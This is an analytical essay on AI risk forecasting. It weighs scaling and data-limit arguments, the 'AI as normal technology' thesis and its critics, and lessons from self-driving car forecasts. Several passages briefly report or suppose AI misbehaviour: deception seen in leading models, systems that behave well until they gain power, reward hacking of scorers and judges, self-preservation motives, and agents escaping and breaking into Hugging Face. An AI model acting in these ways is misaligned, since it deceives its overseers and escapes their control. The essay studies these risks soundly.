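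Some of the people behind the report both doubt scaling and worry seriously about AI. Bengio contributed to its chapter on general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, sat on the panel. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing*, he said the vast investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him because no comparable effort to understand the systems had gone with it. In the same survey, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing general intelligence, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, but this too is a preference about research goals rather than a measure of risk.

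Another of the survey's answers now looks wrong. About 62% of participants thought that symbolic techniques, in which software follows explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. The systems that produced new mathematics in 2026 are neural networks that write out their reasoning, although rule-based proof checkers often verify what they write.

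### Practice without new human text

Reasoning models weakened the argument that a finite supply of text will limit AI, because the later stage of their training needs much less text. Developers can generate millions of problems with checkable answers and train a model on its own attempts, rewarding those that succeed. The supply of this data depends on computation and good problems, and developers can get more of both.

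Anthropic and OpenAI have now published figures that allow something close to a controlled comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set the loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
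| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, or training by reward. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and better at predicting text, but it scored only 10 points higher.

Chollet had used GPT-4.5 to make the same point. It scored about 10% on his first set of ARC puzzles, where people score above 95%, so he concluded that larger models trained on text alone do not acquire flexible intelligence. He contrasted it with a special version of o3, which had already matched human performance on those puzzles by working through each one at length, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes. Chollet has since shortened his timeline. He was right that pretraining, the first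 stage of training on text, was not enough, but anyone who concluded that progress would stop had overlooked the second stage of training.

### OpenAI's loss record

For most of this period, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had stalled. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki wants companies to use this measure to agree on limits to the pace of development.

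GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. Sceptics who said that pretraining had hit a wall were therefore describing a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI. But o1, o3 and agents that could work for hours appeared in the same period.

Pretraining loss began to fall faster with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because under a power law with steadily growing computation the loss falls a little less each year. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects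 more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

Several problems make it risky to extend the new line far. The test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, the author of Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each one is harder to guess, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a sudden improvement two years later. The choice of test text matters more. Raschka mentions that developers tune the share of code in the training mix, and a model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without improving equally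 at everything else.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the best alternative to the idea that progress has permanently sped up. On this reading OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. It applied two years of saved-up research at once, on much larger computers than it had used before. The numbers are plausible. By the 2020 formula, which Kaplan and his colleagues fitted to ordinary web text, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is worth about 30 times the computation, and two years of better methods and bigger machines could provide that.

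If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a catch-up and will flatten. But that reading weakens the data-wall argument just as much, because it means an engineering failure at one company, not a shortage of internet text, caused the flat years. OpenAI later got past the obstacle with much the same text.

### Which doubts survive

The surviving doubts mostly concern reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post from around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, suggested that reinforcement learning was giving a one-time boost. Companies had spent little computation on it at first and were quickly increasing that amount to match pretraining. Once they got there, the post argued, the speedup would end, having brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The slowdown has not happened so far. More than a year later, METR's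 time horizon was still doubling every few months, and pretraining had started to improve again. The logic is still sound, though, because reinforcement learning can't use more than the whole computing budget.

Reinforcement learning also improves models mainly at what developers can check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that three of four measures of capability began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, kept improving at a steady rate. One possible explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. This explanation fits METR's finding that models in late 2026 were still poor at designing useful evaluations.

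Developers are trying to train models for a wider range of tasks. According to the chapter list in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a 2026 interview with an OpenAI researcher, the work is moving from checkable rewards towards messy real-world usefulness. Usefulness is harder to train for because someone has to judge each answer, and a model can learn to get high ratings from the judge instead of doing the job.

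These limits protect against some dangerous abilities more than others. Hacking is easy to check, so we should expect it to be among the skills that improve fastest. Pretraining loss is also easy to check, because it is a single number that a computer can calculate, which makes it a natural target for AI that works on AI research. Testing whether a new pathogen does what its maker intended requires slow laboratory work with real organisms, which better simulation would only partly replace. Long-term strategy against human opponents takes even longer to check and can't be repeated a million times.

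LeCun's argument is strongest for robotics. A robot learns in real time, wears out and breaks things, and simulators poorly reproduce the friction and contact that make handling objects hard. The amount of experience is a smaller obstacle than it looks, since 1,000 robots would together log a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours in 16 hours. Robots still lack a method that learns as much from those hours as a child does, and AMI Labs and others are looking for one. Until someone finds it, an AI system needs people to run the power stations and replace failed chips, so a system that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. I think this is the best argument for a low estimate of extinction risk in the near term, but it depends on robots staying clumsy, and it does not cover a system that is indifferent to its own survival or a person who uses AI to make a disease.

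A shortage of text could also make AI harder to control. Kaplan warns that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and a natural limit on text would give them the same reason. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers intended. A practitioner who lowers the capability factor because text is running out should therefore consider raising the loss-of-control factor.

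## Does slow deployment keep the danger away?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable, so a new breakthrough does not trouble them much. In their view, a model in a laboratory changes very little, and bringing it into hospitals, banks and factories takes decades. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is the fullest argument that slow deployment limits the danger. It gives no probabilities, so any extinction estimate drawn from it is the reader's inference.

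### Four stages, each with its own speed

They divide the progress of a technology into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which may need new habits, kinds of organisation and laws. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship, gave an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, putting it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

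Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had replaced the big steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same. The gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they liked and rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared those early owners with companies that now want AI agents as drop-in replacements for staff. He thinks the reorganisation will take decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

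Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical formulas with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used the neural network design behind today's language models. They attribute much of this lag to safety concerns, because nobody can foresee every condition a complex model will meet, and regulators insist on caution. Epic's sepsis alarm is one of their examples.

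Some knowledge is also slow to acquire, however intelligent the learner is. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and learning how a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, which society rightly limits.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, so they talk instead about capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this account, the worry about AI has two steps: rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of control. Many people who fear superintelligence work on alignment because they think nobody can block the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor would block it by limiting what capable systems can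 access and do.

They also expect adoption to filter out unsafe systems, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Slow deployment would not catch a system that behaves well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem that developers should check for before and after release. Engineers have reason to worry more than that, because moving from a trivial job to a powerful one is a distribution shift, as a new scanner is for a model that reads hospital scans.

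The essay also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and it would need its own analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it is a serious gap in any argument about extinction.

### From slow deployment to a low estimate

The argument for a low estimate is roughly that AI can cause a catastrophe only if it has power, and that people hand over power slowly enough that faults come to light and institutions have time to fix them.

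The delay does less of the work here than one might expect. Suppose that once dangerous AI exists, it carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year:

| Dangerous AI arrives | Risk per year afterwards | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 2060 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 2060 | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 2060 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Waiting 25 years removes only about a third of the risk. To bring the total risk down to 0.5%, people would also have to use those years to make AI about eight times safer. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description, a prediction and a prescription, and their hope that institutions will use the time well is partly prescription. Narayanan told his audience that the future he wants is not guaranteed.

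They would also like to remove some of the friction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November 2026 that they were setting up STABL, a research organisation that will study what holds back AI's benefits and how to reform the institutions responsible. For example, they want to know whether drug testing could become faster. They may well be right to want less friction, but a forecaster cannot treat it as a fixed protection while its best-known theorists are trying to reduce it. Kapoor and his colleagues propose resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout society, which would have to grow as the friction shrinks.

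### What the adoption figures measure

In December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the bank's latest figures for AI adoption. According to the US Census Bureau's survey, a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Adoption this low four years after the release of ChatGPT fits the normal-technology view well.

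The Census figure counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much they use it or what for. A shop that drafts one advertisement a month counts the same as a bank that runs its back office on agents. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The share of businesses using AI is also the wrong measure of the main danger, because a survey of American business as a whole doesn't show what criminals, armed forces or the few companies that train frontier models are doing with AI.

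Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output instead. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan's account of programming comes surprisingly close to predicting this. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering it to users, and he guesses that writing the code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes

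2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 = 0.79

of the old time, so output rises by about 27%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 50%. The close match is partly luck, since 180% is the top of the range and a third is a rough guess, but the mechanism is convincing.

The study is good evidence that faster coding does not make a software company proportionally more productive, but it provides very little evidence about how fast a hostile or misused agent could turn code into damage. The parts of the job that AI has not sped up include finding out what customers want, fitting the software into their systems and being answerable for the result. An agent that breaks into a computer has no customers and is not answerable to anyone.

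Evidence from the labour market also points to gradual change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that employers had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs, while data centre construction had added 319,000 jobs. Lichtenberg had reported in November that Goldman thought the layoff wave was only delayed. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes output per worker rising quickly in a few industries that use AI heavily, where payrolls are shrinking. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" after a few weeks away for his wedding.

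Over the same period, AI itself improved faster than nearly everyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts this combination of fast capability gains and slow adoption. They wrote in 2025 that a disappointing model should not convert anyone to their view and that a breakthrough should not put anyone off it. This is consistent, but it makes it harder to argue from slow adoption to safety. If capability can get this far ahead of adoption, a low adoption rate is no evidence that the models inside the laboratories are weak.

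### Where friction is least

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in the summer of 2025 and disputed six of its claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Its members think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful organisations, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They cited Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which had called itself "MechaHitler" days earlier because of an untested update. The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. The AI Futures Project also cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital having decided that they should.

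Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users turned to one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That 12% is too far below the other survey's 76% for the two surveys to have measured the same thing, and the question Narayanan and Kapoor cite is much more specific.

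Their answer works well for the economy but much less well against the other half of the objection, that *AI 2027* requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model the day it works. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, a step *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026.

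Many accounts of losing control of AI begin inside a developer, before any public release. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly followed this pattern, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests and no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected defences outside the AI company, such as better cybersecurity, to contain an agent that escapes and copies itself. Hugging Face's defences did not keep the agents out. This was only one intrusion and nobody died, but it tested the kind of defence that their argument relies on.

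Slow deployment may favour attackers. A criminal can use a new model at once, while a hospital or a water company needs budgets, approvals and testing before it can use the same model to find its own weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more, because defenders can search their own systems first, and note that Google already uses language models to look for flaws in open-source software. But only defenders who have adopted the tools have this advantage. If adoption takes decades where failure is most dangerous, slow deployment could raise the risk from misuse.

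### The other five objections

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI's learning loops are long because today's systems learn poorly from experience, and future ones may learn better. Narayanan's best counterexample is medicine, where trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however clever the drug's designer is. Both points seem right, though the need for trials slows the development of cures but not of weapons.

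A second dispute is about whether superintelligence makes sense as a concept. The AI Futures Project likes a spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) that applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size, and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a long thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a person, yet a jumbo jet is clearly bigger. The spoof is a fair answer to the complaint about definitions, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's more interesting claim that people with AI tools will keep up with AI acting alone in most fields. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome is chance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, given how much forecasting has improved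 since the 1980s.

Comparing AI with people who have AI assumes that the people's own AI is on their side, which is a weak point when the comparison is applied to extinction risk. The AI Futures Project writes that no defence is left if the defenders' and the attackers' systems have both gone wrong.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about whether control can succeed without alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls could work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, and could provide valuable time even if it did not. It compares stronger AI to a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an agency that expects spies also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

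The fifth objection is to the phrase "speculative risk", which Narayanan and Kapoor use for cases where the true risk might be zero and more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same class, but not nuclear war, whose risk they say reflects the unpredictability of events. The AI Futures Project doubts that the two classes are so distinct. It notes that the risk of nuclear war seems unsettled too, since a quarter of forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. It also points out that in early March 2020 some commentators treated a global pandemic as too speculative to act on.

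Calling a risk speculative doesn't justify putting its probability near zero. Astronomers estimated the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth and kept tracking it while they were still unsure.

The last objection is that slow deployment may only delay the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world after their normal-technology period, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen computers. The AI Futures Project guesses that this puts powerful AI 50 to 100 years away, and answers that the danger would then fall on today's children, who would want a head start on preparing for it. An estimate of the risk by 2100 also has to cover the later decades of the century, and a forecaster who makes no predictions about those decades has not shown that they are safe.

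Narayanan and Kapoor never answered the six points individually. They said the reply mostly "talks past us", because it treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement and they do not. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

### What both camps signed

In July 2025 members of both camps attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre in Washington, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November.

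They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will be at least as important as the internet. They thought models might match or beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They all wanted more transparency from developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and agreed that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centres.

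Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were already producing important new mathematics in 2026. Mathematics came first partly because it needs no laboratory, but both sides had still underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would grow, as Todd's forecasters had.

The statement's final point matters most for the argument from slow deployment. Both camps agreed that rapid AI improvement inside a company, kept secret from everyone else, would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such improvement would get very far, but they signed a warning about a danger that could build up before anyone outside the company had adopted the improved AI. That warning fits poorly with their general rule that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it.

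### Slow effects and slow danger

There is good evidence for slow economic effects from business surveys, software output, employment and the history of electricity, and these sources mostly agree. In the post *ai is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, a critic grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but denies that this is the question that matters.

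Slow economic effects don't imply that danger will arrive slowly unless AI can become dangerous only through the same gradual process that makes it useful to ordinary firms. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment. They write that these arguments "don't overlap much", so a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

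The premise is plausible for a faulty system that a power company installs after years of testing, but much less so for a model on its developer's own computers, a criminal who downloads one, or an army rushing to deploy one. The share of American businesses using AI could stay at a quarter for the next ten years without slowing any of these three.

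## What does the history of self-driving forecasts teach?

Many engineers learned from self-driving cars how hard it is to deploy AI. Cars drove themselves in demonstrations for decades before the public could hail one, and companies repeatedly missed the dates they had confidently set. People who worked on those cars often expect the rest of AI to follow the same course.

### From the desert to 14 cities

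In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won. In November 2007 six teams finished a third race on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and drive among other cars. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which later became Waymo.

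After that progress, it seemed sensible to predict that self-driving cars would arrive soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said in a TED talk that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduced a chart of 20 such predictions by executives, dating from 2017. None of the 18 that had fallen due had come true. Tesla did start a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each.

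Most of the companies gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Lyft sold its own in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started a regular service in San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman whom a human-driven car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that month and ended it in December 2024.

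Waymo continued, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Its service reached 14 cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

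Popa's story was about a setback at Waymo. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Roadworks are a standard example of the long tail, and the leading company's cars were still mishandling them 22 years after the first race.

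### How safe the cars are

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The human figures exclude freeways and account for some parts of a city being more dangerous than others. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, because people fail to report many of their crashes.

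An independent study reached a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people on a small sample, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study covers surface-street driving that Waymo chose to take on, so it provides little evidence about snow or cities the company has avoided.

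Deaths are much harder to compare. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than that, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.2 per 100 million). Waymo took about 17 years from the start of the project to drive that far. Directly measuring the risk of a rare disaster therefore took that long even for a machine that people could test on real roads every day.

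### Scoring Rodney Brooks

Brooks's forecasts are a good test of the sceptics' judgement because he published them with dates. On 1 January 2018 he made several dozen predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He revisited them in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and scored some before they were due because he saw no chance that they would turn out wrong.

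| Brooks's prediction of January 2018 | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Waymo served 5 cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Waymo would have to add 36 cities by the end of 2027 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis in a major city with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in their area, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | About eight years too late, unless remote helpers disqualify it |
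| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area, no earlier than 2027 and by 2031 | Brooks knows of no city that has considered it, except perhaps Singapore | First date almost certainly right, second doubtful |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, no earlier than 2028 | Nobody has reliably demonstrated even one kind | Almost certainly right |
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning, between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Right, though he did not foresee what it would be |

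This is a far better record than the executives'. The disputed prediction is the one for 2032. Brooks grants that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he predicted, but says it doesn't count because people help the cars remotely, reportedly every few miles. California's figures suggest that help is much rarer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car might get advice without stopping. Brooks has since agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city prediction. If he applied that rule to the 2032 prediction, it would clearly be wrong.

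The "no earlier than" form also makes his record look better than it is. Such a prediction fails only if something happens early, so a person who says "not before 2028" about a hundred ambitious products will be right about most of them, including those that never arrive. Technologies that do arrive are a more informative test, and in the one clear case so far he was too pessimistic.

Sceptics can also draw too broad a lesson from a failure. In January 2024, after Cruise's collapse, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described as "ultimately validated" the people who had doubted robotaxis, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. Less than three years later, Waymo was in 14 cities and investment in AI had grown enormously.

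### The march of nines

Karpathy ran self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and says that many of his intuitions about AI come from those five years. In his October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last:

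error rate = 10⁻ⁿ after *n* equal amounts of work

A self-driving demonstration can succeed with a system that is only 90% or 99% reliable. Karpathy remembers a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, which made him think the product was close. But a car that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles will complete about 90% of 10-mile rides without one, and on those rides the passenger can't tell it from a car that makes one every 100,000 miles. Karpathy now says he is extremely unimpressed by demos, which is a reasonable response to that experience.

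The rule also gives roughly the right length for the delay. Patel put the human standard at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is about 5.6 nines when counted per mile. A car that errs every ten miles has one nine. Karpathy thinks his team got through two or three nines in five years, and at that pace the other 4.6 would take between 8 and 12 years. The wait from his perfect ride to Waymo's general service in San Francisco was about ten years. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation applies one company's pace to another company's cars, and counting per trip would change the numbers.

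Engineers who lived through the self-driving forecasts watched a problem that looked nearly solved take up most of their careers. They see the same pattern when a language model does something astonishing in a demo and then gets a customer's refund wrong.

But the rule is less pessimistic than it sounds. If every nine takes the same amount of work, the error rate falls tenfold each time that amount of work is done, with no built-in limit. The rule also doesn't specify how quickly the work gets done. At its latest doubling rate, METR's time horizon grows tenfold in about a year. If errors simply compound over the length of a task, that is about one nine a year, at least one and a half times Tesla's pace, though agents in real workplaces are improving more slowly.

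### Does the lesson transfer?

Patel said that much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognise what they saw. Today's models already have much of that common sense, he argued, so putting them to work in a new field might be more like moving a finished car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that somebody has to fill. He did agree with Patel that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, saying "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

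Karpathy defends the comparison for serious software, where one bug can leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He is right about a bank's code, which nobody should leave to an agent until the agent is extremely reliable. Much other work on a computer requires far less reliability. If an agent's experiment fails, a researcher loses some computing time and runs another. If its proof is wrong, a proof checker rejects it.

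How many nines of reliability a system needs depends on how much its failures hurt whoever operates it. Waymo's mistakes can lead to recalls, bans and lawsuits, while a criminal loses almost nothing when an attack fails. No hospital would install software that works once in 100 tries, but a gang could use attack software with that success rate against 10,000 hospitals and get into about 100. The slow process of adding nines therefore delays useful products much more than it delays misuse.

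The comparison with self-driving cars applies best to an AI that tries to take power secretly and by itself. Such a system would resemble a driverless car in that one visible mistake could bring in the authorities, but it would have no remote helpers to call when it got stuck. Waymo's fleet still needs those helpers, and many of its cars can fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights and asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A practitioner can fairly cite this as evidence that a machine that normally works well may still depend on people in an emergency.

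But worried specialists also describe scenarios other than a secret takeover by one unaided system. Reliability would speed up the gradual loss of control that Karpathy expects, because people hand over more to a system that rarely fails.

### Mathematics came early

Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

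AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest of the school competitions, was a bigger surprise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave an average 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. People who worry about AI also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

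The Olympiad alone does not prove the superforecasters wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But they also underestimated AI's scores on the other benchmarks in that tournament, and the experts, who knew the technology, were closer. If the superforecasters had expected faster AI progress, their extinction estimate would have been higher, though perhaps not by much, since the estimate in the follow-up that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070 was only 1%.

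AI systems can practice mathematics much more easily than driving, and mathematical work is much easier to check automatically. No general adjustment toward faster or slower progress would have corrected both the enthusiasts' forecasts of 2016 and the forecasts made in 2022.

### Choosing the class

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no reference class for AI extinction is clearly correct, an example of what statisticians call the reference-class problem. Their objection also applies to the comparison with driverless cars. "AI that could overpower humanity by 2100" belongs with technologies whose promoters promised too much, such as driverless cars, but also with computer tasks that AI mastered years before experts expected and with technologies that engineers built after long delays.

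Any single class also holds less evidence than it appears to. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short record by adding one success and one failure to it. After 18 failures in 18 tries, the chance of success next time is 1/20, or 5%. But the executives in Brooks's chart were all forecasting the same technology during the same period of excitement, and the same technical problems made them all wrong. If they count as one failure instead of 18, the formula gives 1/3. The true chance that the next confident promise will be kept probably lies between the two.

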